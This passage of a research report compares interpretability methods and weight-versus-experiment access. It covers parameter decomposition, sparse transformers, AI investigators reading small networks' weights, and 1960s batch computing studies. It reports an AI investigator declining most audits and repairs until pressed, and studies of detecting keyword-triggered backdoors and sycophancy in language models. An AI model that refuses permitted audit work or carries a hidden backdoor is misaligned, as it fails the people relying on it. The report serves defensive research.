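Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the team work, reports that the loop ran 400,000 times and covered 13 billion tokens. Based on its published dimensions, the scoring network had about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it scored. By a rough count, the decomposition took 10²⁰ operations, around four times as many as training the model. One modern data-centre GPU could do that in about three days. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a leading model. If it did, decomposing GPT-4 would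 cost over $300 million, based on the $78 million that RAND cites for training it.

The search allowed up to 38,912 components and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. With all the components included and the leftover part of the weights removed, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When Braun and colleagues kept only the components that mattered for each token, the error rose to about 3, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. Explaining the model's prediction with only about 205 components per token therefore leaves out much of what the model has learned.

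The decomposition also meets the removal condition only loosely. After 20 rounds of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, the difference from the original predictions was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 rounds it was 40, which is far worse than useless. The team argues that complete resistance to such a search is unnecessary, because a determined adversary can exploit random noise, but doesn't know how much resistance is enough.

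### Exploring the components

After the decomposition, a program collected up to 30 example texts for each component and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words. These labels are preliminary, and some are wrong. For example, Gemini failed to identify that two components respond to a token's position near the start of a text rather than to its meaning.

The researchers then found a query component and a key component in the second attention layer that are active on nearly every token. Together they direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query components had little effect. The pair works across several heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would see only parts of it.

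Another query component was strongly active on most forms of "to be", but it often made no difference to the output. The team compared texts and noticed that the component mattered mainly after "it", "there" or "here". They then looked up which key components it interacted with most strongly, and found one for "it" and another mostly for "there". Attention plots showed that the query component and the key component for "it" sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

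Each of these questions depended on the previous answer, as in the exploration that Nanda describes, but the team could answer them by looking up example texts, scores for pairs of components and attention plots. The team first had to invent the pair scores, which took several adjustments, including one for the distance between tokens and one that used recorded activations to determine whether a pair raises or lowers attention. Once those scores existed, a researcher could have answered the whole series of questions without working directly with the weight matrices.

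Explaining a single prediction takes more computing because it requires a further search for the components behind it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the team's search found 150 components behind this prediction. A less strict search found only six, which are easier to understand but leave out most of what the model is doing. They form two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting the verb "lost". These six alone raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the team partly restored other components in the most damaging way.

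The researchers also edited the model by hand. They changed the write direction of a component that recognises the first character of an emoticon, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, though they had picked the task because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

### Decomposing only part of a model

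Researchers who care about one behaviour can avoid most of the computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the parts of the weights that matter for chosen target texts. A catch-all component holds the rest of each matrix. Training removes varying amounts of the catch-all on target texts, so the small components have to reproduce the model's behaviour there. The catch-all stays in place on all other texts.

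The researchers decomposed the same four-layer model for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, and found 1,638 components. This took about 7 percent of the computing used for the full decomposition. A model made of only these components predicted CSS fairly well but failed on every other language they tried. Given English text, it tended to predict "the" regardless of the context.

Their largest model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embedding. The decomposition targeted only two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". It found 248 components, some of which mattered for only one of the lines. When the researchers swapped the write directions within two pairs of these components, the model began to complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions for other text hardly changed. This is better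 evidence for the decomposition than a good reconstruction, because the training did not optimize the components for swapping.

The components depend on the chosen texts. In the four-layer model, the same two lines involve 77 components in the targeted version and 1,708 in the full one, partly because the targeted version merges components that always work together on its texts. The targeted version may also miss backup mechanisms. If two parts of the model do the same job, the search can keep one and leave the other in the unexamined catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey found early signs of this in the CSS case. Such omissions are a serious problem for anyone trying to confirm that a model has forgotten something.

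Repeated runs also give somewhat different components. The match between two full decompositions of the four-layer model was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Some of this variation is harmless, since one mechanism can often be divided in several equally good ways. Repeated targeted runs on the two Python lines agreed much better. A company that wanted to publish a fixed list of components for outside researchers would have to choose one run among several.

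In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) were able to work with a much larger model by breaking down one matrix at a time. Their method learns features from the model's activations and ties each weight component to one feature, so that the component is active only when that feature is present. The components have to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD checks the model's final predictions. Training on a single matrix used 2 billion tokens.

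Cao and colleagues tested the components by showing a language model judge five texts and asking it to pick the one that came from a different component. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. On a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the judge succeeded 57 percent of the time with the new components and 22 percent with VPD's. On GPT-2 small, the figures were 68 and 37 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to VPD because the new method drops two of VPD's hardest requirements, that components add up to the weights and that the unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to their method, they got mixed or worse results.

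They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and compared the result with a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. The circuit helps the model answer "Mary" when given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody. Several of the new components matched known steps, such as detecting that John's name appears twice. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating "John".

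### Models trained with most weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers trained to keep most of their weights at zero. In one of these models, trained on Python code, about 99 percent of the weights are zero, and the rest form small, readable circuits. A weight of zero has no effect, so researchers have far fewer weights to explain.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether each remaining weight makes sense on its own. A program sets a single weight to zero, finds the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most, and shows them to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini then proposes up to 100 short Python functions that each pick out the places where the weight should matter. For example, a function might select every token that follows an opening quotation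 mark.

To score a function, the program first restores the weight only at the places the function selects. Suppose the model's error is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight at the selected places brings the error down to 2.002, the function has recovered 80 percent of the effect. The program then restores the weight only at the other places. If the error is then 2.009, those places account for only 10 percent. A function passes if it selects no more than half of the text, the selected places recover at least 75 percent of the effect, and the other places recover at most 25 percent. In the strictest version, the function has to pass reliably on ten more samples of text that Gemini hasn't seen.

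| Model | Weights at zero | Passed on the original text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | About 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | About 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | None forced | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, general text | None forced | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights sampled from the feed-forward blocks. The abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31 percent. By any of these counts, individual weights in sparse models are much easier to explain than those in ordinary models, but most still have no short description. The gap between the last two columns shows how easily a language model can produce an explanation that fits only the text it was given.

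The procedure is the same for every weight, so it would make a good batch job. But a language model writes thousands of small functions during the procedure, and the SL5 draft would require testing and a signature for each one. A company could avoid this by running the functions outside the enclave. The functions use only the text, so the enclave would need to receive only a list of positions, which is data and not code.

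The bigger obstacle is that no company sells a model like this. The sparse models in the study have tens of thousands of nonzero weights, and a company could use one only as a stand-in for the model it sells.

### Connections between learned features

The WeightLens method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues relies on connections between transcoder features in different layers. Each feature has a vector that it reads and a vector that it writes. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one is, to a first approximation,

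activity of the earlier feature × (its write vector · the later feature's read vector)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so a program can compute it for every pair without running the model on any text, whereas the activity depends on the text.

A strong connection can therefore be unimportant in practice. Suppose a later feature reads (3, 1). One earlier feature writes (2, 0), which gives a connection of 6, and another writes (0, 4), which gives 4. Suppose also that, in texts where the later feature is active, the first has an average activity of 0.1 and the second has an average activity of 1. The first then contributes 0.6 on average and the second contributes 4, so ranking them by weights would put them in the wrong order.

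Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that this happens with real features. Many features depend on context, and even their strongest-looking connections don't always hold from one context to another. They cite earlier work by Ameisen and colleagues, who averaged each connection's influence over many texts and often got results far from the raw weights. WeightLens therefore checks its candidates by running the model. The largest model in the study was Gemma-2-2B, which has between 2 and 3 billion parameters.

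A program could list the strong connections in advance, but it couldn't save every connection. With 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, there are about 87 billion pairs of features in different layers, which would take up about 174 gigabytes at two bytes each. A researcher who later wanted the weaker connections of one feature would need another job or a service that could look them up.

### What researchers need once the computation has finished

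The methods differ in how far they have scaled, and in how much of the model someone would have after collecting every part.

| Method | Largest model so far | What all the parts together contain |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based decomposition | Toy models | The whole model |
| Stochastic decomposition | One layer of GPT-2 small | The decomposed weights |
| Adversarial decomposition (VPD) | 67 million parameters | Everything except the embedding |
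| Targeted decomposition | 85 million parameters outside the embedding, for two short prompts | What the model uses on the chosen texts |
| Components tied to features | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B, or all 72 of GPT-2 small | A working imitation of those matrices |
| Explanations of single weights | Pythia-70M | Descriptions, without the weights |
| Connections between features | Gemma-2-2B | With the transcoders, an imitation of the feed-forward blocks |

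A company that released a full VPD decomposition would be releasing the model. In the 67-million-parameter example, the components come within 0.01 of the original's error even without the leftover, so a thief would need only the components and the embedding. The components would also be no easier to smuggle out than the weights. Each one holds 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 of them hold between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the matrices they came from. An outbound limit that protects the weights would therefore protect the full set of components too.

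Targeted decomposition reveals less of a model's weights. If the 12-layer model has the same width as the smaller one, as its size suggests, the 248 components for the two Python lines amount to at most about 1 percent of its weights. The CSS components could amount to as much as a fifth of the weights in their model. A company could release the components for one narrow behaviour, but it would have to keep track of what it had released, because enough targeted decompositions would cover most of the model.

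Researchers can do much of the exploring without receiving any components. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* has a display where anyone can browse the small model's components and see the texts where each one matters. A company could keep the components in the enclave and offer a similar display through a narrow interface. The labels for 10,000 components would take up about half a megabyte. The attention layer that the team studied most closely used 15 query components and 48 key components, so there are only 720 pairs to score for each head and distance. The service could also let researchers run a text, switch a component off, or point its output at a chosen word, without showing them the numbers inside the component. With such a service, researchers could have done the work on "it is" and the emoticon edit interactively.

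Researchers would still have to wait for review when they wanted a new kind of score or changed the decomposition itself. Goodfire advises expecting a good deal of tuning when applying VPD to a new model, mostly of two learning rates and how strongly the method favors using few components. An approved program could accept these as settings, but the team also changed the method itself many times during development in response to results. It did some of that work on toy models and a small model trained on simple stories, which would not need protection.

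Review adds proportionally less time here than it does to quick calculations. Suppose a researcher makes ten changes to the code, each run takes three days, and each review takes two. With review, the work takes 50 days instead of 30, a much smaller increase than in the search for induction heads. A decomposition of a leading model would probably run for much longer than three days, so the researcher would be waiting mostly for the computer.

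## Whether seeing the weights adds to running experiments

Suppose a company builds a narrow interface that lets researchers run any text and record or change any activation within seconds. Some researchers think its users would still miss things they could learn only by looking at the weight matrices. If they are right, an interface limited to experiments can't be enough, however fast it is.

### How activations can mislead

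Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that methods such as sparse autoencoders may find features of the activations (patterns that help summarise the recorded numbers) instead of features of the model (the quantities that its later layers use).

A smaller version of one of their examples uses only two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, while the second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The next layer adds the two outputs. For x = 3 the activations are (3, 0) and for x = −3 they are (0, 3), so the sum is 3 both times. A researcher who records the activations will find two features, "positive" and "negative", but the sign of x has no effect on the rest of the model. A researcher can see this immediately from the next layer's weights, (1, 1).

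Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model doesn't use. If two inputs always lie on a curve, the activations will show the curve even if the model treats the inputs as unrelated. In another of their examples, a model stores colour and shape separately, but a sparse autoencoder learns "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because then only one feature is active at a time.

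Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Chughtai and Bushnaq note that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from the two kinds of model get similar scores. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so the scores probably reflect the text to a large extent.

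Experiments also cover only the inputs that somebody tries, while the weights determine what the model does with every input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two particular tokens appear side by side. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a test of a million random pairs has a 0.04 percent chance of including the one that triggers the misbehavior.

### Replies to the argument

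In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one commenter suggested changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Another answered that this gives some evidence but can't distinguish a true feature from one that merely resembles it. In the two-neuron example, raising the first neuron from 3 to 4 raises the output to 4, as a researcher would expect from a "positive" feature. The researcher would notice the mistake only after making the same change to the second neuron and getting the same result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that changing a chosen set of directions can likewise have the intended effect on the model's behaviour but mislead researchers about the mechanism.

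Gradients work better in this case. For the two neurons, the gradient of the next layer's output is (1, 1) whatever the input, so it shows what the next layer does without anyone looking at the weight matrix. An interface that returns gradients therefore reveals some of the weights. A commenter pointed out that taking gradients also solves Chughtai and Bushnaq's original example, which has ten neurons.

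Several commenters thought that an imperfect breakdown would still be valuable. They argued that researchers who knew a model represented "red" and "square" could accept not knowing whether it stored them together or separately. The reply was that the raw neurons also contain all this information in some form, and the whole difficulty is finding the form the model uses.

Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument is narrower than the title of their post suggests. They object to analysing each layer's activations in isolation, and they suggest three remedies: guessing the model's structure in advance, using activations or gradients from several layers, and using the weights. Only the third, which parameter decomposition follows, requires access to the weights. They doubt that any public multi-layer method handles all their examples, but they accept that they have no conclusive argument, which is why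 the title includes "may be". Their post is a good reason to distrust an interface that covers only the residual stream at a single layer, even if such access is enough for most current work. It is a much weaker reason to reject an interface that provides gradients and activations from every layer.

One commenter raised the reverse objection, that a person who knows every weight of a classifier separating A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

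### Three kinds of access to the same network

Toy examples can't show how often any of this matters in practice. In November 2026, several groups tested this more directly, using language models as the investigators. Unlike with human investigators, the experimenter controls exactly what the model sees and can start again with a fresh copy.

The tests followed a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, edit and write the weights of small networks, an ability the researchers called weight-space programming. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), critics soon objected that the report had combined different kinds of experiment. Only three relied on raw weights alone, the critics said, while in every experiment on a language model Astra could also run Python code.

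Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated these conditions. They trained small networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict who would die within a month. The networks had between 105 and 38,401 weights. Most had one planted relationship, such as a risk that rose once a certain laboratory value passed 6. The laboratory values were invented, so medical knowledge couldn't help. Astra was the main investigator, and it worked under three conditions:

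- It received the weights as text and had no tools.
- It had a calculator, a tool that ran Python code, with the weights loaded and a function that returned the network's predictions.
- It had the same calculator with the prediction function but no weights.

Astra had three tasks. In the reading task, it had to explain the network and write a simple formula that imitated it. In the audit, it had to find a group of patients whose predicted risk was anomalous. Liu and Yang trained the network for the audit on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 percent of patients. In the repair task, Astra had to edit the weights to correct the prediction for that group. The target was to raise the group's log-odds of death by 1.6, which multiplies the odds by about five, without changing anyone else's prediction.

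| Task | Weights as text, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read: planted relationship found | 12 of 12 runs at 353 weights, 5 of 6 at 1,217, 8 of 12 at 3,457 | 27 of 27, up to 38,401 weights | 12 of 12, up to 38,401 weights |
| Audit: affected group found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Audit: false alarms on an unbiased network | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
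| Repair: group's log-odds raised by 1.6 | 2 of 3 answers changed the network's shape, and the third missed the tolerance | Raised by about 1.49, but other patients' log-odds moved by 0.2 on average | Not possible |

The audit and repair figures come from runs with an extra paragraph of instructions that told Astra to make reasonable choices and give its best estimate. Without that paragraph, Astra declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs, usually saying that the question had no unique answer. An evaluator could easily have mistaken these refusals for an inability to read weights.

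Without tools, Astra failed on larger networks because it couldn't do the arithmetic. It described how the network behaved near one average patient and extended that description to all patients. With the calculator, it could compute predictions for thousands of patients, and seeing the weights as well made no measurable difference. Three other GPT-6 models also read the networks accurately with the calculator and the weights, though they did worse on the audit.

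Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered and access to the weights didn't. This conclusion is fair for these tasks, but the design couldn't have shown much of an advantage from weights, because Astra already found every planted relationship without them. The relationships were also easy to find by experiment. About 40 percent of patients had a laboratory value above 6, so even a small random sample would include many of them. Liu and Yang didn't test a flaw that affects one input in a billion, which would be much harder to find by experiment.

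### Where the weights added little

Investigators who had only the weights were poor at working out what a network's inputs and outputs stood for. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and no tools. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs, however, Claude named the dataset with about 90 percent confidence. It had noticed that the output weights fell into two groups, which were the vehicle and animal classes.

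Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it misidentified every pair of classes that it interpreted. It also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and gave it as its best guess when Ahmed had scrambled the weights. In another case, it described a highly accurate classifier of satellite images as one for animal photos. These were mostly single runs, but they support the commenter's point about A and B. The weights contained the division between the groups, and Claude supplied the labels from memory. Someone with an interface could have checked those labels by running a few pictures through the network.

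Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found a similar limit in networks that play simple video games. Astra and Claude each named the game correctly in 12 of 12 attempts but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were getting real information from the weights. Most of that information came from the first layer. Each weight there corresponds to a square on the game's board and a kind of object, so a few lines of code can turn the layer into a map that a person can read. Sean Goedecke, one of the critics, had already pointed this out.

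To test whether Astra could recover more than a game's map, the team trained networks on three games it had designed. In one, moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it. In another game, it missed that a spaceship was firing the objects the player had to dodge. An auditor would need to know these kinds of details about a network, and running the game would show them quickly.

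The most publicised result of the MIT report also depended heavily on experiments. Astra edited 0.016 percent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Kundu repeated this with Claude, whose edits raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. But the original model had repeated itself until it ran out of space in 93 percent of its answers, and every answer it finished was correct. The edits mostly stopped the repetition. Claude found no edit that helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

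Claude discovered the repetition by running practice problems. Part of its edit was equivalent to raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, and Kundu found that this part alone brought the score to about 21 percent. Many ordinary APIs let users change the temperature. The rest of the edit made "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely, and an interface could allow those changes too. Kundu's figures support critics' objection that the gain depended on the starting settings, since the unedited model scored 19.6 percent in a trial run at a higher temperature.

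### Where the weights helped

Seeing the weights most clearly helps with precise repairs. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted faults in networks of 433 to 4,801 parameters that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. In most of the faulty networks, two of the four rules had always applied together in training, so the network had learned only one. Given the written rules and the weights but no tools, Claude identified the fault in 16 of 18 networks and repaired all 16, typically by changing three parameters.

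Further training also repaired every network, and a service such as Tinker can provide that without showing anyone the weights. But it changed nearly every parameter, which makes it harder to be sure that no other behaviour has changed. Claude's small edits make this easier, although they may not carry over to larger models. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests this ability, concludes that language models still lack the precision to fix faults without damaging other behaviour. In Liu and Yang's repair task, a short script did slightly better than Astra, though it too had to edit the weights.

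Reading the weights had a less clear advantage for finding the faults. Claude found the missing rules faster when it could instead send up to 150 queries to a network. Liu and Yang describe this limited testing as worse overall than reading, and suggest that the number of queries and the available computing matter more than whether the weights are visible. Reading was also a poor way to confirm that a network was sound, as Claude cleared only two of the five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer.

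Seeing the weights should help most with hidden triggers, which experiments are least likely to find. Three of the radiotherapy networks made a mistake only when a structure was missing from the request and the treatment volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. At most one in 400 random requests meets both conditions, so 150 random requests would include such a case less than a third of the time. But Claude found only one of the three triggers from the weights.

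Goworek and colleagues tried something similar on language models with 190 million parameters. They poisoned one so that it wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword, then asked Astra to pick it out from a pair by reading the weights as text. Ordinary test texts would probably have missed the difference, because they don't contain the keyword. Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the model had been poisoned throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it had been poisoned afterwards, a score that could easily be luck.

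Astra gave the wrong explanation even for its ten correct answers. It noticed that training had changed the weights for some rare tokens in one model but not in the other, and took those tokens for the trigger. The tokens had probably come from the gibberish, and Astra never found the keyword. When the team hid backdoors in adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, Astra did no better than chance. A company could use the first result as a reason to investigate a model further, but it would still not know what the model does.

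Kundu's test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, shows what experiments can add to the weights. Given three pairs of models, Claude picked the sycophantic one in all six attempts from the weights alone, where Astra had failed in the MIT study. Adding a tool that showed what each model's attention heads attended to didn't improve this score, but it raised Claude's average confidence from 72 to 87 percent. The heads that Claude named with the tool all passed Kundu's check on new prompts, while those it had named from the weights alone all failed. But the check measured attention, and Claude's claims from the weights were about what the heads copy, so those claims remain untested. Kundu had also supplied the models' vocabulary and embedding, which may have made the choice easier than it was for Astra.

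Investigators can sometimes recover a complete mechanism from weights. In the MIT study, Astra had written a network that plays Breakout. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude and a separate copy of Astra to translate it into ordinary Python. The two models could use code to analyse the weights but were not allowed to run the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

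This result is impressive, but the network was unusually easy to read. Astra had used only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights, most of them as on-off switches, whereas training sets nearly all of a network's weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) likewise describes networks written by language models as programs in network form. It also rebuilt 21 language-task networks written in a separate study by Singh and colleagues, and 99 percent of those networks' parameters were exactly zero. Success on these networks is better evidence about models designed for readability, like OpenAI's sparse transformers, than about ordinary ones.

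The copying heads that Claude found in Kundu's small language models are better evidence, because those models were trained normally. But Kundu had first identified the heads by running the complete models on repeated random characters, a simple experiment that a researcher could also have done through an interface.

### From small networks to frontier models

A model with a trillion parameters is about 26 million times the size of Liu and Yang's largest network. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight took about 2.6 tokens of text, so writing out such a model would take 2.6 trillion tokens. No investigator could read that much text the way Astra read the small networks. Anyone studying the model's weights would need code to select and summarise them, so the conditions without tools are a poor guide to how useful weights are to a researcher.

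Experiments also become harder as models grow. Liu and Yang's larger networks took 20 numbers as input, and their predictions mostly changed smoothly from one patient to the next. A language model accepts any text, and changing one word can change its answer completely, so the finding that predictions alone were enough may not hold for language models. But a good interface would also provide activations, which Liu and Yang's third condition didn't.

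The investigating models' skills are also changing quickly. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5 got 28 of 29 right in July 2026. Newer models may soon find the triggers that models failed to find in November 2026. Human specialists might also notice things these models missed, but none of the studies tested people.

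None of them compared the two kinds of access that companies have to choose between for interpretability, either. A direct comparison would give two groups of investigators the same language model and plenty of computing power, let one group see the weights and the other only run experiments on activations, and ask both to explain a mechanism that neither knew beforehand. Until someone does this, the evidence favours experiments for finding out what a small network does, weights for making a precise change to it, and neither for explaining how a large model works.

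Liu and Yang's results do support the researchers' wish for quick answers. Astra typically spent 13 minutes on a network with the calculator and ran code 7 to 15 times, and it could look at each result before writing the next piece of code. If each piece had needed a two-day review, the same work would have taken 14 to 30 working days, even in the condition where Astra never saw a weight. Astra might have managed with fewer, longer programs, but Liu and Yang didn't test that.

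## Experiments comparing interactive and batch computing

People who have to wait for answers might adapt by planning more carefully and putting several questions into one program. If they did, losing interactivity would slow their work less than we would estimate by just counting the waits. The best controlled evidence comes from the 1960s and 1970s, when computing centres with one large machine had to choose between running every program as a batch job and time-sharing, in which several people worked at terminals while the computer switched between their programs fast enough to answer each of them promptly. Time-sharing needed more expensive equipment, so managers wanted to know whether it saved enough working time to pay for itself.

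### Debugging with a two-hour wait

The first known controlled comparisons came from the System Development Corporation in California. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) describes two of them. In the main one, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs. The Algebra program had to evaluate equations that a user typed in, and the Maze program had to find the only path through a maze of 400 cells. Six people debugged Algebra interactively and Maze in batch, and the other six did the reverse.

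The interactive programmers used the company's time-sharing system as they normally would. The researchers simulated batch processing by having programmers submit written instructions to a member of staff, with a turnaround time of two hours. Most batch centres of the time were much slower, but most of the programmers still complained. Everyone wrote the first version of each program away from the computer. Timing started once the program compiled without serious errors, and stopped when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly. Time spent waiting for results counted as working time.

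The other experiment used nine trainees and two easier problems, sorting numbers and solving a four-cube puzzle. In the non-interactive condition, trainees ran their own programs but had to log out after every attempt. They usually waited minutes, not hours, for another turn.

| Group and problem | Hours, interactive | Hours, non-interactive | Computer seconds, interactive | Computer seconds, non-interactive |
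|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, Algebra | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
| Experienced, Maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Trainees, sorting | 0.71 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 109.1 |
| Trainees, cube puzzle | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290.2 | 875.3 |

On average, interactive work was faster on all four problems. For the experienced programmers, a small number of waits for batch results could explain the whole difference. The gap was 15.7 hours on Algebra, or about eight two-hour waits, and 8.3 hours on Maze, or about four. Sackman and colleagues thought the advantage might disappear if batch turnaround approached zero.

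The trainees' results suggest the opposite, because their advantage was much larger than the time they spent waiting for a terminal. Sackman and colleagues suggested that programmers who can use the computer whenever they need it don't have to "warm up" and recall the details of the problem each time. This might also explain why the interactive trainees used less computer time. The experienced programmers tended to use more computer time when they worked interactively, perhaps because they chose to use trial and error to save themselves effort.

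The statistics are weak because so few people took part. The experienced programmers' raw hours did not differ significantly between the modes. When the researchers took square roots of the hours, which reduces the influence of a few very long times, the difference reached the 10 percent level. When they also adjusted for how quickly each person had written the programs, it reached the 2.5 percent level, which means that chance alone would produce such a large difference about one time in 40. The differences in computer time never reached significance. For the trainees, the significance levels were 13 percent for hours and 8 percent for computer time.

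### The programmer who took 170 hours

The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest took 6. Sackman and colleagues considered such individual differences perhaps their most important practical finding, more important than the difference between modes. Other writers quoted the 28 to 1 ratio for decades as a measure of how much programmers vary.

Dickey's *Programmer Variability* (1981) pointed out that the ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. The slowest programmer had used batch and machine language, the computer's own numerical instructions, while the fastest had used time-sharing and a high-level language called JTS. Three of the 12 programmers had used machine language, and another was new to time-sharing. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

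The slowest programmer's 170 hours also distort the comparison between modes. The six people who debugged Algebra in batch took about 301 hours in total. Without the slowest, the other five averaged about 26 hours, which is less than the interactive group's 34.5. This doesn't show that batch was faster, since the interactive group's times also varied widely and it had its own slow members. When Dickey looked only at the eight programmers who already knew JTS, time-sharing was 2.53 times as fast, mainly because of batch's two-hour turnaround, though he gave no margin of error. Time-sharing therefore still comes out ahead after his correction, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which programmers are included.

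In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) found that within a single mode, the slowest person took 14 times as long as the fastest, or 9.5 times as long without the people who used machine language. He also objected to comparing the slowest person with the fastest, because the ratio tends to grow as more people take part. He preferred to compare the typical person in the slower half of each group with the typical person in the faster half. In data from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, the slower half usually took about twice as long, which is still much more than the typical difference between two experimental conditions.

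By Prechelt's measure, the slower half in the more varied group took 3.3 times as long as the faster half to debug Algebra, and 2.4 times as long to debug Maze. Batch users took on average 1.5 times as long as interactive users on Algebra, and 3.1 times as long on Maze. Individual differences were therefore clearly larger than the effect of mode for Algebra, but not for Maze. A company that compared notebooks with reviewed jobs by giving each to a few researchers could easily mistake differences between the researchers for a difference between the two setups.

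### Lampson's criticism

Butler Lampson, a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on a rival time-sharing system, criticised the main experiment as soon as it appeared in a journal. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* (1967), he accepted the numbers only as rough signs of which mode was better, because the sample was small and the times varied so much. He thought better experiments would help more than elaborate statistics.

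Lampson's main objection was that the interactive condition wasn't very interactive. After changing one line of a JTS program, a programmer had to recompile the whole program, which took 10 to 15 minutes at the terminal for a program like Algebra. The alternative was to patch the running program in machine language, using numerical addresses. On the better systems then arriving, the computer checked each statement as the user typed it, and changing a line took about 10 seconds. Lampson wrote that the company's system often looked to its users like a batch system with a short turnaround.

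The experiment may therefore have understated the value of good interactive tools. The two-hour batch turnaround, short for its day, may have had the same effect. Sackman and colleagues acknowledged a possible bias in favor of time-sharing, because their computer normally ran that way and they had to simulate batch processing.

Lampson also dismissed a graph in the journal article that related debugging time to turnaround time. The researchers had never varied the turnaround, so they had to assume the relationship was linear. He considered it an open question whether working interactively was much better than getting batch results in five minutes. The same question arises for reviewed batch jobs, since a company might be able to make review fast without allowing notebooks.

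Lampson estimated that a comparable computer rented for $350 an hour and that a programmer cost at least $10 an hour. At those prices, the programmers' debugging time cost more than twice as much as the computer time they used. He concluded that it often made sense to have the computer do more of the work, even if interactive users consumed more computer time.

### Ten comparisons and 51 Army jobs

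By 1970, Sackman had collected ten comparisons, including the two from his own company. *Interactive Programming* (Reaser and Carrow, 1975) reprints his table. The median advantage in working hours was 1.2 to 1 in favor of time-sharing, so a job that took six days in batch would take five with time-sharing. The median advantage in computer time was 1.8 to 1 in favor of batch. Users generally preferred time-sharing.

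The individual results varied considerably around these medians. Of the nine studies that reported working hours, five favoured time-sharing, three favoured batch and one found no difference. The largest advantage for time-sharing was 1.9 to 1, in the trainee experiment, and the largest for batch was 2.1 to 1, in a 1967 study by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig. Results for computer time were more consistent, with eight of the ten studies favouring batch.

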